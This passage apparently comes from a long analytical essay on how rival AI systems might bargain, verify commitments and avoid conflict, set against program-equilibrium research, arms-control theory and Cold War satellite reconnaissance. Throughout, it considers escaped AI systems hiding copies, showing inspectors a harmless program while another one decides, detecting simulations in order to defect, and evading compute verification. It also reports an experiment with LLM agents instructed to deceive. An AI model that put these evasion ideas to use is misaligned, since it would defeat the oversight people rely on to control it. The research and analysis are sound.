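DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a program that decides both what to do and whom to show its private information. B's program could open its records only if A's program will leave the backups alone and split the savings from peace evenly. Otherwise, B's program reveals nothing and fights. If A's program meets these conditions, a strong B gets 0.7, and A gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would get from a war. A weak B has to reveal its weakness, but it gets 0.3, which is also more than it could get by fighting.

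They prove that players can reach any efficient outcome this way, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, under these conditions:

- Players can withhold private information, but they can't present false information as true.
- Commitments are binding, and each player's commitment can depend on the others'.
- All players start with the same probabilities for one another's secrets and can base their actions on a shared random signal.
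- Each player, whatever its secret, expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it and told it nothing.

If A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, A expects 0.5 from the arrangement above. A would expect only 0.4 if B fought regardless of what A did, so the last condition holds for A.

The first version of the result uses commitments that must recognize one another exactly, so they are as brittle as Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's simulating program, which reveals information and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A rival can exploit this to gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff if ε is 1%, and at most about 11% if ε is 5%.

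The simulated programs must also be unable to detect that they are in a simulation. Otherwise B's program could cooperate whenever A simulated it and defect in the real encounter. This would seriously weaken the approach for AI systems that can recognize a test.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither institutions nor AI systems today are transparent enough, or able to commit firmly enough, to meet these conditions. A may also learn B's secrets as soon as it reads B's code, before revealing anything in return. To prevent this, B could keep the code for its strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, A and B could each put a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what the two programs had agreed to do. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else, but A and B would both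 have to trust it.

### Is the code on show the code that runs?

The program FairBot analyzes is only a few lines long, but a large AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can yet predict from these numbers how the model will behave in every situation. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving things about a large neural network's output may be difficult or even impossible. This is one reason they prefer simulation, since A can run B without understanding it.

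Simulation has a different drawback because A needs a working copy of B. If B supplies one, A could study it for weaknesses. B might instead show only its model's prompt, but as Oesterheld told Filan, A would then not know the weights, and so would know much less than the theory assumes.

Even a perfect understanding of B's code wouldn't help A if B ran a different program. B could send A a harmless program and let another one make the decision about the data center. DiGiovanni and Clifton name this as an obstacle to using their design in practice. The problem doesn't arise in Tennenholtz's model, where both players give their programs to a computer that runs them as written.

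Smart contracts on Ethereum come close to that model. Anyone can read a contract's code, and the computers that maintain the ledger all run it. A and B could use a contract to exchange money on agreed terms. But the contract controls only what is on the ledger, so it couldn't stop B from deleting A's files. Some processors can certify which software they have loaded. This would help A check the code behind B's other actions, but only on that machine and only if A trusts the hardware.

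Copies make the problem worse. If B has a hundred copies and shows A the code of one, the other 99 may be under no commitment. B could also replace the copy that A inspected right after the inspection. A would have to check every copy repeatedly, and it might not know about all of them.

A's checks can deter B from cheating even if they miss some false programs. Suppose A detects a false program with probability *d* and then defects. Showing a false program is worth 5(1 − *d*) + *d* to B, or 5 − 4*d*, while honesty is worth 3. B therefore has no reason to cheat if A detects at least half of all false programs. But if a successful betrayal destroyed A and was worth 50 to B instead of 5, A would have to detect about 96% of them. Reading code is therefore more promising for everyday disputes over servers than for preventing a first strike that would destroy a rival.

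All of this also requires contact, so it can't help two systems that stay hidden from each other.

### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can now play these games themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand strategies by reading their code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

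The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. To check whether it relied on helpful names in the code, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name with a meaningless string, and its accuracy fell only to 84%. Mistral Small, a weaker model, improved from 40% to 80% on the original code when they asked it to reason step by step. Programs that made random choices were harder for models to predict.

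These models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But a rival would be trying to fool its reader, unlike the people who wrote the 239 programs. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code as a sign of cooperation. He thinks the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

In a second experiment, agents that all used the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the data center example. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players moved around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gained a point for taking a coin of its own color and lost two points if the opponent took one of that color. Each program could read the other's code while playing. The agents played ten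 matches. Between matches, they saw the result and their opponent's program, then wrote new programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

Some agents were told only to maximize their own payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive whenever it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost some points to the other two types, but not many. They mostly protected themselves by writing defenses against their opponent's previous program.

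Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to calculate which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximized their payoff took over from any starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on which type was common at the start.

The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves and don't need its code. The cooperation in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models could cooperate in a single encounter by reading each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which agents that learned by trial and error and were transparent to each other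 didn't converge on cooperation.

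## When openness helps an attacker

An AI system that inspects a rival closely enough to trust it may also learn how to destroy it. Governments have faced the same problem for at least a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this problem is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

Coe and Vaynman start from a puzzle much like Fearon's. Arming uses up resources that two rivals could save by negotiating, yet the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. The obvious explanation is that each side fears the other will arm in secret, and Debs and Monteiro showed how that fear can lead to preventive war. Since a state can end the secrecy by letting inspectors in, Coe and Vaynman ask why states usually refuse.

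### Two thresholds

A deal to limit weapons must let inspectors see enough that the inspected side would not gain by cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The deal must also limit what inspectors see, so that their own side gains more by keeping the deal than by using what it has learned to attack. This is the security requirement, and the tension between the two is the transparency-security trade-off.

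Suppose B has a hundred sites and promises not to build a certain weapon at any of them. A's inspectors see a randomly chosen share *s* of the sites. The deal is worth 6 to A and 4 to B. If B builds the weapon at one site, it gets 10 if the inspectors miss that site and nothing if they find it. Cheating is therefore worth 10(1 − *s*) on average, and B keeps its promise once *s* reaches 60%.

A could also attack the sites it has seen. If that attack is worth 10*s* − 2 to A, where *s* is the share of sites inspected, A attacks when *s* is above 80%. Inspections that cover between 60% and 80% of the sites satisfy both sides, so a deal is possible.

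Now suppose A could disarm B after seeing only 50% of the sites, perhaps because records at one site point to others. B cheats if inspectors see less than 60%, and A attacks if they see more than 50%. No level of inspection works, even though both sides would prefer the deal to an arms race.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections gave A no military advantage, some deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain by cheating. B could open up until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and the inspections would never have to be perfect. Secrecy can therefore explain an arms race or a preventive war only if giving it up is also dangerous. The result assumes that inspectors with enough access could find any violation, which is more plausible for missile factories than for software.

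### Saddam's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. The United States could not verify from outside what weapons Iraq had. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons program for years, and outsiders discovered it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

The inspectors wanted to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was meanwhile helping his opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost every time Iraq obstructed a visit, the inspectors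 were trying to reach a site tied to both the weapons programs and Saddam's security.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The pattern of obstruction is good evidence that Saddam's safety mattered, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion, because Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended and, as Braut-Hegghammer argued, sanctions were likely to stay whatever Iraq revealed. Coe and Vaynman also point out that an American-led team searched Iraq thoroughly after the invasion, so sufficient inspection was possible. By then, however, Saddam's government had fallen, so inspections could no longer endanger it.

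Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft. A factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could tell the difference. Britain refused to admit them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which Britain could tolerate only while other countries didn't know. The British feared revealing this weakness more than they feared showing inspectors where to strike. They were worried about France finding out too, since it relied on a British promise of help against Germany.

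In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth and radar technology. In later talks, the Americans proposed a sensor at the exit of one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the two countries signed the treaty in 1987. By then, Soviet leaders had concluded that their military's secrecy mostly covered up waste and incompetence.

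The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, but the negotiators' records show that they repeatedly worried about the trade-off.

### Sensors that find hidden weapons

In the example, A learned about B's sites only from inspectors. Suppose A's own sensors can also find a share *u* of the sites that inspectors haven't visited. A then knows the locations of a share *s* + *u*(1 − *s*) of B's sites, and it attacks when inspectors see a share greater than (0.8 − *u*) / (1 − *u*).

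| Share of uninspected sites that A finds by itself (*u*) | Most that inspectors can see before A attacks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |

If inspectors still have to see 60% of the sites to deter cheating, a deal becomes impossible once A can find more than half of the remaining 40% by itself. This happens only if the sensors show where a site is but not what B does there. Sensors that also revealed cheating would reduce the need for inspectors, as spies did for the naval treaties and satellites later did for some nuclear ones.

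Lieber and Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that technology was making nuclear weapons much easier to find and destroy. They summarize the argument in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Governments protect these weapons by putting them in hardened shelters, hiding them or building many of them. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. At the 2017 rate, one warhead fired at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, compared with 182 at the 1985 rate.

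An attacker would want to destroy every silo. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the chance of doing so is about 13% with two warheads per silo and 82% with three. Press writes in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that until recently planners could use no more than two per silo, because one warhead's explosion might destroy the next warhead. Better accuracy has greatly reduced that problem.

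Hidden weapons are harder to attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, drones, radar satellites and unattended ground sensors have made the search easier, and AI helps pick out targets from the data. Lieber and Press warn that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be destabilizing, because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy.

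### Could AI find submarines and mobile launchers?

Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s. In peacetime, most nuclear weapons are in known places, and the main exceptions are a few submarines at sea. AI-assisted engineering could make satellite networks and missile defenses cheap enough to build in very large numbers, so an attacker might tolerate missing a few weapons. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), military hardware could become ten times cheaper.

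Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are more doubtful. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they agreed that AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and greatly shrink the area an attacker must search for mobile launchers. But radar barely penetrates seawater, and the ocean is noisy and huge. Defenders can also play recordings of submarines, build decoy launchers or hang netting over roads. An attacker would have to find every submarine at once, without being able to test the plan, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

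In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI that processes sound from listening devices offered a real, though gradual, improvement. Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are hard to find today. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for their conclusion in the case of American missile submarines.

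Other countries' submarines may be less safe. Stefanick (2025) points out that Chinese and Russian missile submarines stay near home, so they can't rely on the size of the ocean to hide them. They depend on attack submarines, ships and aircraft to endanger anyone who comes looking. Chen, in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, reported bolder claims from a Chinese defense industry study of AI-assisted submarine hunting. But a government that wants to frighten its rivals has a reason to exaggerate such results, and DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raised the possibility of a bluff.

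For now, submarines in the open ocean look much safer than mobile launchers on land, but defenders may not know when that changes. Winter-Levy noted that a state could use AI to get far more out of intelligence it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. In the example, B wouldn't know that *u* had risen from 30% to 60%. It might admit inspectors to 65% of its sites, believing this was safe, when anything above 50% would now lead A to attack.

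### What inspectors of an AI system would learn

Much of what A would need to know in order to trust B would also help A attack it.

| What A learns about B | Use in checking a promise | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights, the numbers that make up the model | Shows which model B is running | Lets A study B for weaknesses |
| Where it runs | Helps A look for undeclared computing | Shows A which machines matter to B |
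| Where its backups are | Helps A look for copies that haven't made the promise | Tells A whether B would survive |

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when a capability is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian technology, because inspections must then be more intrusive. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe add that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states don't want to limit the civilian ones. Software is a difficult case for all these reasons.

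It also brings the two thresholds close together. If one undeclared copy can break B's promise, A has to know about nearly all of B's copies to trust B. To earn that trust, B would have to give A almost the same list that A needs to eliminate it.

Recent work on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns governments checking one another's projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. In principle, any layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Baker and colleagues expect states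 to be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

The layers closest to ready depend largely on people. A government's AI project employs people who might report a violation, but B has no staff. A could question B's copies separately, though copies that share B's goals would have little reason to inform on it.

Baker and colleagues note that knowing where computing clusters are could help with enforcement. A hostile inspector could use the same information to choose targets.

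Hidden computing is the hardest part to verify. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare supervising known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts. A site just below that size could run several hundred copies of a large model, at the power use per copy estimated earlier. The paper also cites an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is.

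*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also treats secret data centers as the hardest challenge. The problem gets worse once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a violator then needs computing power but no human experts.

### Showing one fact at a time

Like the missile sensor, cryptography can reveal one fact and keep the rest secret. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Nobody can practically work out the file from the code, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. B can therefore give A the hash of a file today and show the file later, and A can check whether B has altered it.

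In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data center. An inspector would receive only the hashes, and could later choose some of them to check. The operator would then have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspector. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, a random check of 3,200 records would catch at least one misreported record about 96% of the time.

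Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other, because each could watch the device's output through split optical fibers. But nobody has tested the full design. It also requires every connection out of the data center to pass through the device, and it can't detect a second data center the operator keeps secret.

Revealing a single fact can be dangerous too. If B proves that it has only ten copies without revealing where they are, A still learns that B is weak. Britain's problem in 1932 was much the same, and a better method of proof wouldn't have solved it.

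### Chips and inspectors that both sides trust

Processors that certify their own software are useful here only if both sides trust whoever made them. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge and warn that insecure chips might need replacing. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single way to check a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A and B would depend on the manufacturer even more than two governments would, since neither controls a chip factory.

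A neutral inspector could see everything and report only whether B had kept its promise. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state might refuse because the inspector might favor the other side, or because the other side might infiltrate the inspector, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. A cloud provider is well placed to inspect two companies' systems that run on its machines, but it would shut down A and B if it discovered that they had escaped. An AI inspector of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues suggested, or the sealed box that DiGiovanni and Clifton described for conditional disclosure between programs, would avoid some leaks, but both sides would still have to verify that it ran the promised code.

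### Opening in stages

B could open a few sites at a time and stop if A behaved badly. This limits what B risks at first, but A won't forget what it has already seen. If A must see 60% of the sites to trust B but only 50% to strike, it will be able to strike before it can trust B, however slowly B proceeds.

Inspecting in stages helps more if the information goes out of date. Suppose A inspects 20 of B's hundred sites at random each week, and B moves its copies from those sites after every visit. A never has current information on more than 20 sites. But if B keeps breaking its promise at one site, A has about a 67% chance of finding the violation within five weeks and an 89% chance within ten.

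B could first give A a hash of each entry in a list of its sites, then reveal only the entries A picks. That would prevent B from changing the list after learning A's choice, but not from leaving a site off it. The method also assumes that a few weeks of cheating aren't enough to win, and it works poorly for a large data center, which B can't move.

### Becoming hard to disable before opening up

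B can also raise the second threshold by making itself harder to destroy. As in the earlier example, if a hundred copies share no weakness, A is very unlikely to eliminate them all, even if it knows where each one is. B could then safely show A the whole list of locations, as long as the survivors could retaliate.

If B opens its records before making more copies of itself, there is a period when A knows where B is and can still destroy it. If B makes the copies first, A may attack because it thinks B is preparing to dominate it. B could lower that risk by keeping the extra copies switched off, but only if A could verify that they were off.

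Lieber and Press's warning about nuclear cuts also applies to agreements between AI systems. A limit of ten copies each would make A and B easier to inspect, because there would be fewer places to check, but it would also make either of them easier to wipe out.

Openness makes a rivalry safer when A can see enough to trust B but couldn't destroy enough of B to gain from attacking. If A learns enough to destroy B before it has seen enough to trust B, openness makes the rivalry more dangerous. Each site B opens then makes an attack more attractive, while A still has reason to suspect that B is cheating elsewhere.

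## Satellites and Open Skies in the Cold War

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's planes photograph their territory. The Soviet Union refused. In 1972, the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. Their experience between those dates is a test of whether rivals feel less pressure to hide or strike once they can see each other.

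### An offer to a country with weaknesses to hide

In a later statement, held in ICAAD's online archive of nuclear documents, Eisenhower described his offer as an immediate exchange of military blueprints, along with "mutual air inspection." According to a chronology in the same archive, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, objected in a letter that September. The United States then offered to include its overseas bases and accept the ground inspectors that Moscow wanted, but the Soviets still refused. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, considered the plan a pretext for spying.

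The exchange would have been lopsided. The Soviets already learned a lot about US forces from American newspapers and congressional hearings. But the Soviet Union barred Westerners from most of its territory, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents.

Soviet secrecy also hid weakness. On July 13, 1955, eight days before Eisenhower's offer, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 of the new long-range Bison bombers. US Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed and soon forecast hundreds. CIA economists later studied the tail numbers in photographs and concluded that the factory built the planes in batches of five, not ten. The Soviets may have flown every Bison they had, and some analysts later speculated that the same planes had passed twice. Photographs of Soviet airfields could have exposed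 the weakness, much as inspectors could have exposed Britain's low stocks in 1932.

### The missile gap

The bomber forecasts collapsed in 1957. That November, the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1962. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, writes that Air Force intelligence had essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500 from the bomber forecasts.

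Soviet successes made the number believable. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In February 1959, Khrushchev announced that the country was mass-producing ICBMs. In fact, the missile tested in August was so unwieldy that the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site.

Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength, the opposite of what China had done in Korea, where a strong army pretended to be weak. His bluff may have discouraged an attack and helped him make demands over Berlin, but it also contributed to an American arms buildup. After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs. By August 1960, the CIA's forecast implied that Soviet missiles could severely damage most American bomber bases in one salvo by late 1961. A government that believes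 its bombers are this vulnerable has a reason to attack first in a crisis, so the bluff also endangered the Soviet Union.

American U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, could not settle the matter. They photographed the main missile test centers but missed most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the overflights ended.

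### What the satellites found

Eisenhower had approved a secret satellite program, CORONA, in February 1958. The satellites dropped capsules of exposed film, which aircraft caught in midair. According to the NRO's *CORONA*, an official history from the US agency that runs spy satellites, twelve missions failed and a thirteenth carried no film. The first fully successful mission, launched on August 18, 1960, photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights together. Its pictures showed only objects at least 40 feet across, but later cameras could show objects as small as 5 to 7 feet across.

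The table shows how American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 fell. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for that September) | About 50 |
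| Actual number, from later analysis | 4 | 4 |

The Army and Navy had been closer all along, estimating 50 missiles in August 1960 and "a few" in June 1961. Each service's estimates tended to support its own budget. A large Soviet missile force would have justified more money for the Air Force, which still dissented in September.

For the September estimate, the agencies had good coverage of just over half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes.

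Covering half the area was enough to rule out a large force. With eight launchers at each complex, a Soviet force of 200 launchers would have needed 25 complexes. If each complex had an even chance of lying in the covered area, the chance that analysts would find five or fewer was about 0.2%. But a single extra complex would have had an even chance of escaping notice. Analysts with partial coverage can therefore refute a claim of great strength long before they can give an attacker the location of every target.

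The CIA and British intelligence also had a human source, a Soviet colonel named Oleg Penkovskiy who was spying for them. In spring 1961, he reported that Khrushchev's missile program was mostly a bluff. His report alone did not convince the agencies, but it gave them a reason to believe that the launch sites they had not found did not exist.

The new evidence improved forecasts too. In September 1961, the agencies predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The February 1960 forecast for the same date had been 350 to 450.

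### Telling Moscow that its weakness was known

Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy secretary of defense, later told the broadcaster WGBH that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead.

On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric made this public in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. In the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, Gilpatric said that American forces could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. *Kennedy spokesman* quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. Gilpatric showed Moscow what the United States knew without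 explaining how. Green and Long would recognize this as revealing an effect while hiding the method.

In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric linked the speech to the dispute over access to Berlin and to discussions with NATO allies.

Historians disagree about whether the speech helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Those who think it did argue that it exposed Khrushchev's bluff just after he had backed away from an ultimatum over Berlin. Soviet leaders also began to fear that the United States could locate their few, unprotected missiles and destroy them in a first strike. They could not quickly build more ICBMs, but according to the September estimate they had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach much of the United States from Cuba.

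Other historians emphasize Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961, and his anger about American missiles in Turkey. In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that his main reason was to defend Cuba but added that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* puts some of the blame on the myth of the missile gap, which raised tensions and contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe.

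The speech probably had some influence, because shorter-range missiles were an obvious remedy for the weakness it exposed. But Khrushchev would have known about the imbalance even if Gilpatric had kept quiet. The difference was that he could no longer benefit from American ignorance of it.

Aerial photographs also gave Kennedy time to decide how to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A U-2 photographed the launch sites in October 1962, before the Soviets had finished them all, and Kennedy spent several days considering an air strike before choosing a blockade.

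### How spying became acceptable

Spy satellites pass far above the national airspace that spy planes violate. The Soviet Union objected to American spy satellites at first, then began flying its own in 1962. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that the two countries' satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence.

On May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and an Interim Agreement, which limited the number of missile launchers. Both agreements rely on "national technical means of verification," which include satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or impede verification through deliberate concealment. The concealment rule did not require either side to change its existing practices for building or overhauling weapons.

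These rules still allowed some hiding. The Interim Agreement limited the number of missile submarines, which satellites could count during construction, but it let each side keep its submarines' positions at sea secret. This eased the transparency-security trade-off, since the two sides could verify the limit without exposing their submarines to attack.

NATO members and former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact revived Eisenhower's idea after the Cold War. They signed the Treaty on Open Skies on March 24, 1992, and it entered into force on January 1, 2002. It allowed unarmed observation flights over a member's entire territory. The visiting country had to give at least 72 hours' notice before arriving and submit its route at least 24 hours before takeoff. Inspectors could examine the plane and its sensors, and officials from the host country flew along. The host could also insist on supplying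 the plane.

The treaty limited photographs to a resolution of 30 centimeters, which was sharper than CORONA's best but not as sharp as the best spy satellites'. Any member could obtain copies, so countries without satellites got pictures they could discuss openly. Advance notice of a flight gave the host time to move a truck into a shed but not to hide an airfield.

Members flew more than 1,500 missions before the United States left on November 22, 2020. Russia left on December 18, 2021. Both left partly because neither trusted what the other would do with the photographs. American officials complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and said that Russia appeared to be using the pictures to plan attacks on infrastructure. Russia complained that the remaining members would not guarantee to keep their pictures of Russia from the United States.

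### Do satellites prevent wars?

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010 to see whether having reconnaissance satellites was related to high-casualty military disputes. Such disputes were less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had satellites, and this difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it. The effect was especially strong when both countries had satellites. These results do not show how many wars satellites prevented.

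Early and Gartzke argued in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that an attacker that knows it is being watched can't count on surprise, and that a country that expects warning has less reason to strike preemptively. They added that a satellite, unlike a spy or a hacked computer, keeps working after the target learns about it. Their result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

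The result is still a correlation. For most of the period, the few countries with satellites were mostly rich, powerful and armed with nuclear weapons, and a statistical adjustment may not capture all the ways they differed from other countries. The two superpowers avoided direct war, which fits the pattern, but fear of nuclear retaliation alone could explain that.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows another limit of satellite surveillance. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote on the political science site Good Authority that satellites had exposed Russia's military buildup and might make Vladimir Putin reconsider. They also warned that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. Russia invaded the next month. In a later article for 360info, they acknowledged that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, and described how Western satellite intelligence had helped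 Ukraine find and attack Russian columns.

That case doesn't refute a statistical tendency, and losing surprise may have made the invasion less successful. But many observers watched the buildup and still thought Putin was bluffing. The pictures left his intentions uncertain, and that kind of uncertainty drives a Hobbesian trap.

### Pictures as target lists

The photographs showed both how few missiles the Soviets had and where some of them were. In September 1961, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined how a small surprise attack might destroy most of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. Kennedy did not order such an attack, but better intelligence had made the idea more plausible.

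The United States built some satellites partly for targeting. The Space Review describes ARGON, a mapping satellite that was supposed to supply better coordinates for aiming ICBMs across the North Pole. Its first four missions failed, and the next did not take place until May 1962. The Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024) summarizes an article by the historian Aaron Bateman. According to the summary, declassified documents show that satellites later became part of an American effort to gain a technological edge over Soviet forces. Bateman argues that this effort helped cause an arms competition in space. His argument challenges the usual view that the satellites were stabilizing.

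Even mobile forces were at risk. The United States tried to track Soviet mobile missiles as well as submarines, and Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that this effort achieved more than most scholars had recognized.

Early and Gartzke reply that if everyone knows satellites help an attacker, and the target can't undo the advantage, the target should make concessions instead of fighting. This is Fearon's argument about known strength, and it works only if both sides agree on how much the satellites can see. But Early and Gartzke also note that governments keep the exact capabilities secret. A country that underestimates its rival's satellites may refuse a concession it should have made, or believe that its missiles are still hidden.

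In 1961, the United States had good reason to think it was far stronger than the Soviet Union, and it knew where some of the Soviet missiles were. But it could not be sure it had found them all, and the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe would have made even a mostly successful strike disastrous. Reconnaissance had reduced the fear of a Soviet attack, but its gaps probably also discouraged the United States from attacking.

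### Which AI systems resemble a missile force?

Cold War satellites worked well because the things they had to count were large and slow to build. CORONA flew 145 missions in almost twelve years, or about one a month. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviets needed about 18 months to prepare a launch site even on a fast schedule. If clouds and limited film left each mission with only a 20% chance of photographing a particular site, the chance of missing it on all 18 monthly missions would still be about 2%.

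If B can set up a new copy of itself in an hour, A would need to look every three or four minutes to get 18 chances to catch it. Satellites would not help, because rented processors look the same from above whether B or a bank is using them.

The table compares two kinds of AI system with the nuclear forces of the later Cold War.

| | Nuclear forces | Government AI in a large data center | Escaped AI on rented servers |
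|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible from above?** | Silos, bases and shipyards | The building, but not the model inside | No |
| **Slow to change?** | Months or years | Construction is slow, software is fast | No |
| **Able to survive a strike?** | Submarines at sea | Only with protected copies elsewhere | Yes, if its copies are numerous and don't share a weakness |

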